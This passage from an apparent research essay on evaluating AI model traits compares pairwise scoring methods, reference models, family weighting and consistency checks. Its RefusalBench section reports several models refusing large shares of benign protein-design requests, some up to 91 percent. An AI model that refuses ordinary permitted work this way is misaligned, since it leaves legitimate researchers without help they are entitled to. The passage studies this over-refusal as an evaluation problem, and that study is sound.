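The two choices no longer interact. Each person does best by choosing the model with the highest refusal rate, whatever the other does, so all the weight goes to that model and

$$n_i = q_i - q_{\max}$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove the general result for any additive scale. The result also applies to deviation ratings without a prompt player, because Marris and colleagues show that these ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant in games of this kind.

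If models A, B, C and D refuse 10, 4, 2 and 20 percent of prompts, D gets all the weight, and the scores are -0.10 for A, -0.16 for B, -0.18 for C and 0 for D. The order and the gaps are correct, and adding copies of D doesn't change them. But the models would get the same scores if D were their only opponent, so the calculation only selects the model that refuses most often as the reference.

The name of the trait now matters too. If the annotator labels which answer complies more, C gets all the weight instead of D, and the evaluator measures every model from the opposite end of the scale. With a fixed pool of opponents, renaming the trait this way would only reverse the signs.

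For graded traits, the trait's name can even change the order of the models, although the answers and labels stay the same. Suppose X always writes 300 words, and Y writes 100 words in 60 percent of its battles with each other model and 1,000 in the rest. Their opponents are a 200-word model and a 500-word model. If the trait is "more verbose", the 500-word model beats every other model and takes all the weight. X then scores -1 and Y scores -0.2, so Y appears more verbose. If the trait is "shorter", Y beats every other model and takes all the weight. Y then scores 0 and X scores -0.2, so Y appears terser.

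An extreme reference also wastes data. With 20 models and 100 battles per pair, each model has 1,900 battles, but if one model gets all the weight, every other model's score depends on only 100 of its battles. When strengths saturate, those 100 will be among the least informative, as the comparisons with o3 were in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

Maximal lotteries preserve even less of the refusal scale. The first lottery gives D a probability of 1 and the other three models 0. Repeating the calculation puts the models in the right order, D, A, B and C, but makes the six-point gap between A and B look the same as the two-point gap between B and C. These methods are better suited to finding the most extreme model in a pool, such as when an auditor wants to know which one flatters users most.

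### Equal weight for each model family

A simpler way to handle copies is to group related models into families, give each family the same weight and divide it equally among the members. With F families and $n_f$ models in family f, model i's score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{j \in f} s_{ij}$$

The sum includes the model's strength against itself, which is 0, so that every model has the same pool. The next table compares A's refusal score under three methods, first with only A, B, C and D in the pool, then with one change at a time.

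| Method | Original pool | Four copies of D join | A model that refuses 60% joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per model | +0.010 | -0.045 | -0.092 |
| Equal weight per family | +0.010 | +0.010 | -0.092 |
| Nash averaging | -0.100 | -0.100 | -0.500 |

A scores 0.06 above B in all nine cases, so only the zero point moves. Like Nash averaging, family weighting is unaffected by the copies, but its zero point is the average family instead of the most extreme model. A very different newcomer still shifts that zero point, but by 0.10 instead of 0.40. Nash averaging has an advantage when the newcomer refuses less often than D, because its scores then stay the same, while the family average always moves a little.

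Family weights also work well with near-copies. If the versions of D refuse between 18 and 22 percent of prompts, adding new versions changes their average only slightly. The weights depend on family membership, not results, so a few extra votes can't change them, and renaming a trait only reverses the signs of the scores.

Deciding which models belong to the same family is difficult. For one analysis, Liu and colleagues grouped models whose names start the same way. This rule is easy to apply, but it can group very different models together. GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, for example, differ more in verbosity than many models from rival companies do. The rule can also separate near-copies, because two companies can adapt the same open model and release the results under unrelated names.

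For refusal, how models are grouped into families affects only the zero point. Suppose the opponents are C, D and a new version of D that refuses 5 percent of prompts. A scores about +0.03 if the two versions of D form one family and +0.01 if they count separately. For graded traits, the grouping can also change the order. X scores above Y when two 500-word models share one family's weight, and below Y when each counts as its own family. An evaluator should therefore decide on the families before seeing any scores.

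Grouping models by measured behaviour would avoid relying on their names. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium method is similar in that it treats two choices as near-copies when they lead to nearly the same payoffs. Grouping models on one trait at a time would go wrong, because two unrelated models that both refuse 4 percent of prompts would count as copies for refusal but perhaps not for verbosity, and each trait would then have a different opponent pool. Comparing models on all traits together, or on the wording of their answers, would give one set of families for the entire profile.

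## Would a fixed reference model or an absolute rate avoid the problem?

Even when every model family counts equally, a model's score changes when a new family joins the pool. An evaluator can prevent this by comparing every model with a single reference model, as Findeis and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or by measuring each model's answers without an opponent.

### One opponent for every model

With a fixed reference and fixed prompts, new models can't change existing scores. For refusal, this is enough to put the models in the right order with the right gaps between them. A fixed reference also requires far fewer comparisons than a round robin. In November 2026, the web app that the toolkit's developers publish under the name rdnfn listed 28 models, with GPT-4o as the only reference. On 500 prompts, that design takes 13,500 comparisons, whereas a round robin would take 189,000. Adding another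 model takes 500 comparisons with the fixed reference and 14,000 with the round robin.

The drawback is that a score of zero means only that a model behaves like GPT-4o. In the ten-model study, eight models scored below zero on politeness, but we can't tell from those scores alone whether the eight are curt or GPT-4o is unusually polite. Findeis and colleagues also had a second AI annotator, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the same answers. With its labels, all ten models scored below zero, which suggests that GPT-4o is unusually polite.

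A fixed reference model can also be related to some of the models it is compared with. Three of the ten models come from OpenAI, as does the reference, GPT-4o, so a family effect could make their scores more extreme. For example, GPT-5.3-Chat scored -0.58 on verbosity. The true correlation between its answer lengths and GPT-4o's is unknown, but if it were 0.47, as in the earlier example of related models, an equally wordy but unrelated reference would have given GPT-5.3-Chat a score of about -0.44.

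The reference model's family also limits the choice of annotator. When Findeis and colleagues checked whether annotators favour models from their own family, they ruled out OpenAI's models as the second annotator because GPT-4o was on one side of every comparison.

### What a different reference would probably show

Findeis and colleagues report the model comparison only with GPT-4o as the reference, and the released labels, which rdnfn documents in *Feedback Forensics Annotations*, include no run with a different reference. If verbosity follows the bell-curve model, however, each published score against GPT-4o gives a model's position on a common scale, and these positions predict the scores against any other model in the study. The table therefore combines measured scores against GPT-4o with inferred scores against the other models.

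| Model | Verbosity against GPT-4o | Against GPT-5.1-Chat (predicted) | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.85 | 0 | -0.99 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | -0.58 | +0.47 | -0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | +0.88 | -0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.38 | +0.95 | -0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.74 | +0.99 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 0.36 apart when GPT-4o is the reference, but would score about 0.04 apart if GPT-5.1-Chat were. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap would shrink from about seven standard errors to fewer than three. Similarly, a wordy reference such as Gemini 2.5 Pro would hide most of the difference between GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat.

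GPT-4o is a good reference for verbosity because it falls near the middle of this group. It is less suitable for formality because, according to Claude Haiku 4.5's labels, all ten models are less formal than GPT-4o, with scores as low as -0.80. If newer models become even more casual, the differences between them will be harder to see.

### A panel of references

Using several reference models protects against a poor choice of any single one. Suppose an evaluator averages each model's scores against GPT-5.1-Chat, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting a model's score against itself as zero. On the figures above, this would put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.29 apart, and GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat 0.26 apart. GPT-4o alone separates both pairs slightly better, but using all three avoids the gaps of only 0.04 that a badly chosen reference would produce. Averaging is most useful when the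 evaluator doesn't know in advance which models are typical.

A panel that covers the full range of one trait may not cover the full range of another. These three models also differ widely in their use of bold and italics, scoring -0.50, 0 and +0.71 against GPT-4o. But their scores for ending with a follow-up question are close together, at +0.07, 0 and -0.14, and GPT-5-Chat falls outside their range at +0.46. With 40 traits, an evaluator would need a larger panel or a separate panel for some traits.

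The choice of panel can still change how models rank on graded traits, as the 200-word and 500-word opponents did for models X and Y. The evaluator should therefore choose the panel before seeing the results and publish the score against each reference as well as the average.

### Replacing a reference

A reference model may not stay available. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026, *Same Voice, Different Lab*). GPT-4o's saved answers to the 500 prompts can still serve as opponents. But a withdrawn model can't answer new prompts, and questions that people asked in the summer of 2024 will gradually become less typical.

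To keep old and new scores comparable, an evaluator can run both references on the same prompts while both are available. For refusal, the link between them is a single number:

$$s_{i,\text{old}} = s_{i,\text{new}} + s_{\text{new},\text{old}}$$

If the new reference scores -0.03 against the old one, a model that scores +0.05 against the new reference would have scored +0.02 against the old one. An error in the -0.03 shifts all the converted scores by the same amount, so it affects comparisons between the two periods but not within either.

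Graded traits need the bell-curve conversion before the evaluator adds the scores. Suppose GPT-5.1-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the reference model, and a new model scored +0.95 on verbosity against GPT-5.1-Chat. Adding GPT-5.1-Chat's score of -0.85 would give the new model +0.10 against GPT-4o, but the conversion gives about +0.40. This estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the new model's score. If that score had been +0.96, the estimate would be about +0.46, and on 500 prompts a difference of 0.01 means only two or three answers changing from a loss to a win.

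GPT-5-Chat, which scored +0.23 against GPT-4o, would make a better successor for this trait. If a model scored +0.40 against GPT-5-Chat, its estimated score against GPT-4o would be +0.59, and an error of 0.01 in the measured score would change that estimate by only about 0.01.

Running several other models against both references would test the link between the old and new scores. If the models don't all fit the same conversion, as X and Y would not, the two sets of scores for that trait can't go on one scale.

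### Counting without an opponent

A program can count words, emojis or numbered lists without an opponent or an annotator. These counts also contain more information than pairwise labels. Someone who knows the length of every answer can work out how often one model would write more than another, but the lengths can't be worked out from the labels.

A word count may not capture everything people mean by verbosity. In the toolkit's check against human labels, the two people disagreed about which answer was more verbose in 11 percent of the pairs where both considered verbosity relevant. They may have been judging padding as well as length.

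Measuring refusal usually requires a judge but not an opponent. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) measured how often 19 models refused requests for help with protein design. Each of its 47 tasks had three versions, which differed in the target protein but were otherwise as similar as possible. The benign version used a human protein, the borderline version used one from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version used a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially strict controls. Each model answered every prompt five times, and three AI judges classified the answers.

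The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly sought to make something more harmful, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused them at least 95 percent of the time, and the live results table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, adds a ninth, Claude Opus 4.8. All nine look similarly cautious on these prompts, but their refusal rates on the benign prompts range from 3 to 91 percent.

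| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All three versions | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 91% | 23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 83% | 43 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 75% | 67 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 75% | 67 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 75% | 68 points |
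| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 66% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 46% | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 8% | 13 points |

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Weidener and colleagues argue that a single refusal rate is a misleading way to rank models by safety, because a model can raise its rate by refusing harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall rate but hardly distinguishes benign from dual-use prompts, while Grok 4.20 refuses far less often and distinguishes them best. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but the overall rate rose from 75 percent in 4.6 to 91 percent in 4.7, and nearly all the additional refusals were of benign prompts.

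The last column of the table is Youden's J, the difference between the refusal rates for risky and benign prompts, in percentage points. The score depends on which prompts count as risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points with the dual-use prompts but 92 with the 15 clearly dangerous ones, while the same change lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 38 points to 6. The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts, and the live table uses the clearly dangerous ones.

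The first definition also treats every answer to a dual-use prompt as a failure, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. A separate rate for each type of prompt would be more informative than J in a behavioural profile. Readers could then decide which requests a model ought to refuse.

Even without opponents, the mix of prompts can change the order of the models unless each type of prompt has its own rate. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 refuses 66 percent of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 refuses 75 percent. But if 90 percent of the prompts were benign and the rest dual-use, GPT-5.5 would refuse about 61 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 about 40 percent.

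Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. The four Claude models in the paper refused 10 percent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of benign requests to design an enzyme. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested models on screening protein designs for biosecurity risks, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 18 of 100 harmless items and 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. On Weidener and colleagues' prompts, its refusal rates were 57 and 100 percent.

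Small changes to a model's standing instructions can also have a large effect. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on 36 of the prompts. The overall rates of the two Claude models varied by no more than 7 percentage points, but those of the three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 points. An absolute rate should therefore be reported with the prompts and instructions that produced it.

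### What counts as a refusal?

An absolute refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. In their methods section, Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals plus answers without substantive content. In their results, they count direct refusals plus indirect ones, such as answers that deflect the question. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31 percent under the first definition and 42 percent under the second.

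Neither definition includes partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of dual-use prompts and gave incomplete or heavily hedged answers to another 64 percent. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them outright but gave only partial help on 36 percent.

Partial answers also complicate pairwise scores, because refusal strengths are additive only when each answer either refuses or doesn't. If partial answers are common, annotators asked which answer refuses more are comparing degrees of refusal. Changing the reference model could then distort refusal scores in the same way it distorts verbosity scores.

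Judges can become unavailable, just as reference models can. Applied Scientific Intelligence lost access to two of its three original judges and replaced them before testing Claude Opus 4.8, so part of the drop in benign refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 could come from the new judges. The effect is probably small, because the original judges gave three different labels to only 2 percent of answers, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal. Having the new judges classify Claude Opus 4.7's saved answers would show how large the effect is.

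### Is it easier to judge two answers than one?

Findeis and colleagues give ease of labelling as a reason to compare answers in pairs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

In their check with human labellers, two people first decided whether a trait was relevant to a pair, then which answer showed it more. On the six traits with both figures available, kappa, calculated in the usual way, averaged 0.29 for the first question and 0.60 for the second. The two people therefore agreed more about which answer showed a trait more than about whether the trait was relevant.

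This evidence is only indirect, because deciding whether a trait is relevant to a pair is different from rating a single answer. The second figure also leaves out pairs in which either person considered the trait irrelevant, and those may be the hardest to judge. The result does show a weakness in pairwise strength, which depends partly on relevance, the judgement people found harder to agree on.

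Judging answers one at a time works well for refusal. Weidener and colleagues compared their AI judges with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. On a sample of 150 prompts, the two methods agreed 97 percent of the time about whether the model had refused. Comparing each answer with a second one would add little here. It may help more with friendliness, because there is no obvious line between friendly and unfriendly answers. Testing this would require the same people to judge the same answers both singly and in pairs, which neither group did.

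Comparing answers in pairs cancels some of an annotator's biases, such as a tendency to rate everything as friendly, because they affect both answers equally. Other biases remain even with a fixed reference. On politeness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.47 against GPT-4o when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers and -0.22 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In a smaller run with GPT-4o mini as the annotator, GPT-5.3-Chat's verbosity score was -0.26 instead of -0.58.

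The two main annotators usually ranked the ten models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.83 across all traits. Resampling a single annotator's labels gave 0.93, so random noise explains only some of the disagreement.

### Making traits compete within one model

Krishna and colleagues kept the paired format but compared traits instead of models. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "poetic" or "structured", without revealing its choice. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, read the answer and decided which trait had been chosen. After 10,256 trials with traits from a list of 144, they calculated an Elo rating for each trait. They did this for nine models, which gave a separate ranking of the same traits for each model.

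The rankings were fairly similar, with rank correlations between pairs of models averaging 0.76 and ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. Traits such as "structured" and "systematic" generally ranked near the top, and "sycophantic" was in every model's bottom 15. The models differed most on traits in the middle, such as "playful" and "poetic". In a separate comparison of two OpenAI models, "poetic" ranked 29th for GPT-4o and 124th for GPT-5.1.

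No other model's answers enter these rankings, so adding or removing a language model can't change them. But each trait's opponents are now the other traits on the list. The list includes "systematic", "structured", "methodical" and "precise", which are close enough in meaning to act like clones. Adding more such traits would tend to lower the rating of any trait that usually loses to them. All nine models were given the same list, but a different list could still produce different gaps between the models.

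The ratings also don't measure how much of a trait a model shows. Every point one trait gains comes from another, so a model that is both very playful and very structured can't get a high rating for every trait. Two models could rank "playful" equally and still differ greatly in how often they joke. The instruction makes the model choose between two traits, even though it may show neither in an ordinary conversation.

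This helps explain why two results about OpenAI's models seem to contradict each other. "Structured" rose from 9th place for GPT-4o to 1st for GPT-5.1, yet Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Chat a score of -0.63 for structured formatting against GPT-4o. The two studies used different versions of GPT-5.1, and a structured manner is not the same as headings and bullet points. But even for the same version and trait, the results could both be correct, because a model can prefer structure to almost every other trait on the list and still use less of it than GPT-4o.

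## How can a profile be tested against a change of opponents?

A researcher with a file of released battles can recalculate the scores from different parts of the file and see how much they change, but can't choose new opponents. The recalculation requires each battle's prompt, model names, date and trait label.

### Who met whom

The first step is to tabulate how often each pair of models met, because even a large Arena dataset can have few battles for many pairs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, started with 135,634 released Chatbot Arena battles and kept the 65,636 that were short, single-turn conversations in which the voter picked a winner. Only 146 pairs of models had at least 100 of these battles, and only three pairs had at least 100 in English. A trait profile can also use draws, which this count excludes, but even with 100 battles, a pair's verbosity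 score has a margin of error of about ±0.19.

The table also shows how similar two models' opponent pools are. For each opponent, take the smaller of the two models' shares of battles against it, then add these up. The total, or overlap, is 1 for identical pools and 0 for pools with nothing in common. If a model exchanged its own pool for the other model's, and its strength against each opponent stayed the same, its score would change by at most

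$$(1 - \text{overlap}) \times (\text{its highest strength against one opponent} - \text{its lowest})$$

In the earlier example, models A, B, C and D refuse 10, 4, 2 and 20 percent of prompts. If A meets D in 60 percent of its battles and B meets D in 20 percent, with C as the only other opponent, the overlap is 0.6. A's strength is +0.08 against C and -0.10 against D, so the limit is (1 − 0.6) × 0.18, or 0.072. That is more than the true gap of 0.06 between A and B, so the difference in opponents could reverse their order. Confidence in the order should fall whenever the limit exceeds the gap in the profile.

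The same table is worth making for each month and each type of prompt, because changing the opponents' weights won't make two models' scores comparable if their battles come from different periods or topics.

### Leaving out opponents and families

Next, the researcher recalculates each score without one opponent at a time. If that opponent supplied a share w of the model's battles, the score changes by

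$$w \times (\text{strength against the other opponents} - \text{strength against the one left out})$$

An opponent therefore matters most when it is both common and unusual. The table shows what happens to A and B.

| Battles included | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as collected | -0.03 | -0.02 | -0.01 |
| Without D | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Without C | -0.10 | -0.16 | +0.06 |
| C and D weighted equally | -0.01 | -0.07 | +0.06 |

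B scores higher than A in the full data, but A scores higher when the researcher removes either opponent. If a reversal like this is larger than the margin of error, the original order came from the pairing and not from the models.

Leaving out one model at a time can miss the effect of clones. In the earlier example, adding four copies of D to the pool lowered A's score to -0.07. Removing one copy raises the score only to -0.06, which makes it look stable, but removing the whole family raises it to +0.08. The researcher should therefore also leave out each model family in turn.

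Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested how much removing one competitor can change the Bradley-Terry ratings of the others. In each of seven datasets, they deleted the competitor they expected to have the most influence. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, the deleted model had taken part in 6.2 percent of the battles. Deleting it changed the ranks of 28 other models, by up to ten places. Their figures imply that only about 1.5 percent of the remaining pairs switched order, so most of the ranking stayed the same even in this worst case.

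Removing a model affects the plain trait strengths of only the models that were compared with it. It can also change the adjusted trait scores of other models, because each adjusted score depends on the scores of that model's opponents. The researcher therefore needs to refit the adjusted scores after each removal.

Removing battles also adds noise. As a control, the researcher can delete the same number of battles at random, many times. If random deletion changes the scores just as much, the opponent probably isn't the cause.

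A change in rank alone is weak evidence against a profile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting 0.003 percent of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. However, they searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and a small change is enough to swap two nearly tied models. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the two models' confidence intervals to separate, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. A profile should therefore lose credibility when scores change clearly, not whenever neighbouring models swap ranks.

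### Equal weights and shared opponents

The researcher then weights all opponents equally, and after that weights all families equally. Confidence should fall if the order changes or if the intervals become too wide to show a clear order. Very wide intervals mean that most of the original precision came from one or two opponents.

A stricter check uses only the opponents that both models have been compared with, and gives each opponent the same weight for both models. For refusal, the gap between the two models should be the same against every shared opponent, apart from sampling error. Larger differences suggest that the prompts differed or that the annotator was inconsistent. For verbosity, the gap will normally vary because scores saturate. A gap that changes sign between opponents is more serious, because which model ranks higher then depends on the opponent.

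The prompts may also differ between models. *Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark of how far models defer to their users' opinions, excluded different prompts for different models. It therefore repeats the calculation for eight leading models, using only the 2,434 conversational prompts, out of 5,001, that all eight had in common. The only models that changed rank were three that were statistically tied.

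If the two models have met each other, the profile should also give their direct result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that, on a benchmark with many tasks, adding or removing other models can't change whether one model does at least as well as another on a majority of tasks. The same is true of the strength of A against B. Direct results can form a cycle, so they don't always produce a ranking.

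### Predicting held-out pairs

To test an adjusted score, the researcher can remove every battle between two models, fit the scores to the remaining battles, and predict the results of the removed ones. Removing every battle between the two is important because holding out a random tenth of all battles would leave most of that pair's battles in the fit and hide poor predictions for new pairings.

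Around one prediction in twenty should miss by more than 1.96 standard errors by chance alone. Many more misses, or a cluster of misses within one family, would mean a single score per model is not enough. The researcher should then publish the pairwise results.

Passing this test is weak evidence when there is little data. In the earlier fit with 200 battles per pair, the indirect estimate of the gap between A and B was 0.06. Given the errors in both estimates, any direct result between about -0.05 and +0.17 would have been compatible with it. Medical researchers compare direct and indirect evidence on treatments in the same way, but they often skip this step, according to *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*.

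Predicting later battles from earlier ones tests whether the scores still hold after the prompts and opponents have changed. Large prediction errors are a reason to apply the profile only to the period it came from.

### Resampling by prompt

Each of these checks needs a margin of error. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval. The researcher should sample by prompt, keeping all the battles on each prompt together.

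Resampling battles individually can make the interval far too narrow. Suppose a model and nine opponents respond to the same 500 prompts, each refusing 10 percent independently of the others, and an annotator compares the model's response with each opponent's. If we treat the 4,500 labels as independent, the standard error of the model's strength is 0.006. The true figure is 0.014, because the model gave only 500 responses and each of its refusals counts in nine battles.

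Findeis and colleagues calculated their published intervals by resampling pairs of answers. This is fine for one model against GPT-4o, since each prompt supplies only one pair. For the gap between two models, each round of resampling should use the same prompts for both scores, so that anything unusual about GPT-4o's answers affects both.

Related prompts should also be resampled together. *Pander Score* builds its prompts from 349 propositions, so its robustness check resamples the propositions. On average, 137.9 of the 138 clear differences between models on conversational prompts survived this resampling, and leaving out any one of seven subject areas reversed none of them.

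### The triangle test

Three models that have all met one another allow a test that needs no fitted scores. Let $x_A$ be 1 if model A refuses a prompt and 0 if it answers, and define $x_B$ and $x_C$ in the same way. An accurate annotator's label for A against B is then worth $x_A - x_B$. Adding the labels around the triangle gives

$$(x_A - x_B) + (x_B - x_C) + (x_C - x_A) = 0$$

This is true of every prompt, so it is also true of the averages:

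$$T = s_{AB} + s_{BC} + s_{CA} = 0$$

If the annotator compared the same three answers each time, the sum should be exactly zero, with no allowance for chance. Any prompt with a different sum has inconsistent labels, and the researcher can read the answers to find out why.

When each pair answered its own prompts, chance matters, and the test becomes

$$z = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{AB}^2 + \text{SE}_{BC}^2 + \text{SE}_{CA}^2}}$$

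Medical statisticians use this formula for trials of three treatments. In an example from *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research*, two treatments differed by 0.99 when researchers compared each with a third, but by 0.6 in a head-to-head trial. Researchers usually treat a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a sign of inconsistency, and *Characteristics of a loop of evidence that affect detection and estimation of inconsistency* also uses this rule.

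Even if every label is correct, the sum can be large because the pairs were compared on different prompts. In the earlier example, A and B refuse 18 and 8 percent of sensitive prompts, and A refuses 2 percent of everyday ones while B and C refuse none. If A and B are compared on sensitive prompts and the other two pairs on everyday prompts, the strengths are +0.10 for A over B, 0 for B over C and -0.02 for C over A, which add up to +0.08.

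*Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* (Higgins, Jackson and colleagues, 2012) lists similar causes in medicine: different patients, different versions of a treatment, and trials from different periods. The last two correspond to a model that changed under the same name and to battles from different months. The paper also explains that the mismatch is a property of the whole loop, so the sum can't show which of the three comparisons is faulty. Adding a fourth model helps, because a faulty pair should then produce a large sum in more than one triangle.

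A small sum is weaker evidence than a large one. According to the *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool*, loop tests generally have low power to detect inconsistency. For models A, C and D with 200 separate prompts per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.05, so only sums above about 0.10 in magnitude can be distinguished from zero. Detecting a sum of 0.03 with 80 percent probability would take roughly 4,700 battles per pair.

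The test also misses consistent mistakes. An annotator that never recognises a polite deflection as a refusal will still produce a sum of zero, even though its refusal scores are wrong.

For graded traits, the sum can differ from zero even with perfect labels on the same prompts. If A writes more than B and B more than C, the labels for A against B, B against C and C against A are +1, +1 and -1, which add up to +1. The same happens with refusal when one model refuses outright, another hedges and the third helps fully. In the earlier bell-curve example, the strengths between models at levels 3, 2 and 0 add up to about +0.40. The bell-curve conversion brings this sum to zero. A sum that remains large after conversion suggests a cycle, a different distribution of lengths, or one of the faults that affect refusal.

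The ten-model study contains no triangles, but Findeis and colleagues have released the models' answers. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers with Gemini 3 Pro's on the same 500 prompts would complete a triangle with GPT-4o.

### Opponents compared with annotators

A change of opponents may matter less than a change of annotator. When Findeis and colleagues relabelled the ten-model study with Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap between two model families typically shifted by about 0.1. They used the ChatGPT models as the baseline because neither annotator is related to them. The table shows how much higher each family scored, relative to the ChatGPT models, with Gemini as the annotator than with Claude.

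| Trait | Gemini models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Gives conclusions without full reasoning | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Makes more confident statements | +0.39 | +0.04 |
| Uses more casual language | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Uses more bold and italics | -0.10 | -0.25 |
| Is more verbose | -0.04 | +0.03 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the ten models was steadier, with the rank correlation of 0.83 reported earlier. For verbosity, the opponent probably matters more than the annotator. By the earlier estimate, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1-Chat as the reference would shrink the gap between two Gemini models from 0.36 to 0.04. For confident statements, changing only the annotator can change a gap by about as much. The zeros for refusal mean little because refusals were rare.

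Han and Kim isolated the judge's effect on votes for the better answer. Five AI judges from three companies re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models (33 pairs). Each judge saw the same battles with the answers in both orders, so differences between the judges' rankings can't come from the opponents.

The researchers compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They had preregistered a prediction that the median tau across judges would be above 0.8. It was 0.67, which corresponds to six of the 36 pairs being in the opposite order. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.89, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17.

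Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its low score. Without Luna, the median was 0.78, still below the threshold. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Tau is a coarse measure with only nine models, and agreement with voters doesn't prove that a judge is right. The result still shows that keeping the same opponents is not enough to make a ranking stable.

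Agreement between two judges also did not prove them right, because Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same mistake on one of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Both matched the voters on the other 22.

A judge's bias can also create an opponent effect. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's models about 0.25 higher than voters did, or about 0.5 on the strength scale. If Anthropic's share of another company's opponents rose by 20 percentage points, replacing opponents that Luna judged as voters did, that company's score would fall by about 0.1. The leave-out checks are therefore worth repeating with a second annotator. If removing a family changes the scores under only one annotator, the cause is probably how that annotator treats the family.

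### What a draw means

Strength counts a tie as zero, so a model's score moves towards zero when more of its battles end in ties. This would be reasonable if a tie always meant the two models were equally matched. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for arena votes, where 30 to 40 percent of battles end in a tie.

They went through three datasets in chronological order, predicting each battle from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after draws, predictions improved by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

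Draws had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were and more to do with the prompt. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37 percent more likely for prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35 percent more likely for highly objective ones. Bakshi and colleagues found more draws between closely related models. The two results are compatible because unrelated models can have similar ratings and still write very different answers.

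Easier prompts can therefore make a model look more average in a trait profile. If kappa is 0.5 and relevance falls from 0.9 to 0.6, strength drops from 0.45 to 0.30, even though the model wins the same share of the battles that produce a clear label. The researcher should compare relevance across opponents. If relevance varies a lot while kappa stays steady, the change in strength comes mostly from ties.

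Ties in trait labels differ from draws in votes, because the annotator in Feedback Forensics can choose "neither" only when a trait doesn't apply. For refusal, counting "both" and "neither" separately is useful because it gives each model's refusal rate, whereas strength gives only the difference between the rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, one model alone refuses 85, the other alone refuses 5, and both refuse 15, so their refusal rates are 10 and 2 percent.

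### What a published profile should state

A reader can repeat most of these checks if the profile includes the following information.

| Item | Minimum to publish |
|---|---|
| Opponents | The exact version of every model, and how the evaluator grouped them into families |
| Weights | The number of battles for each pair, and any reweighting |
| Prompts | Their source, languages and topics, the filters, and which prompts each pair shared |
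| Dates | When the models wrote the answers and, for an arena, when the battles took place |
| Annotator | Its exact version and instructions, the order of the answers, and the treatment of ties |
| Range | The lowest and highest value of each score across the pools tested |

The range should cover the gaps between models as well as their scores. In the example with opponents C and D, A's refusal score is 0.06 higher than B's in every pool that they share. Their score ranges alone would make the two models look impossible to separate, because A's runs from -0.10 to +0.08 and B's from -0.16 to +0.02. The gap reverses only in the original data, where the two models have unequal pools.

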